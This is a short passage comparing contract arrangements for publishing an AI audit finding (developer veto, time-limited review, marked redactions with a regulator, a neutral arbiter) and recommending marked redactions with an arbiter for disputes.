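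| Arrangement | What the public learns | Risk to the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer veto | Possibly nothing | Lowest | Bad news can disappear |
| Time-limited review | The failure, after a delay | High unless the contract also allows redactions | Trade secrets outlast the deadline |
| Marked redactions and a regulator | The failure and the reason for any gap | Low if the regulator is secure | Depends on a capable regulator |
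| Neutral arbiter | The failure and possibly a safe description of the cause | Low if the arbiter is secure | Disputes take time and money |

Marked redactions work best for this finding, with a short review beforehand and an arbiter only for disputes. The contract should specify what happens if the arbiter misses the deadline, because otherwise the developer benefits from every delay. A fair default would let the auditor publish the failure rate and the fact that training contributed to it, while withholding the explanation of the method until the arbiter decides.
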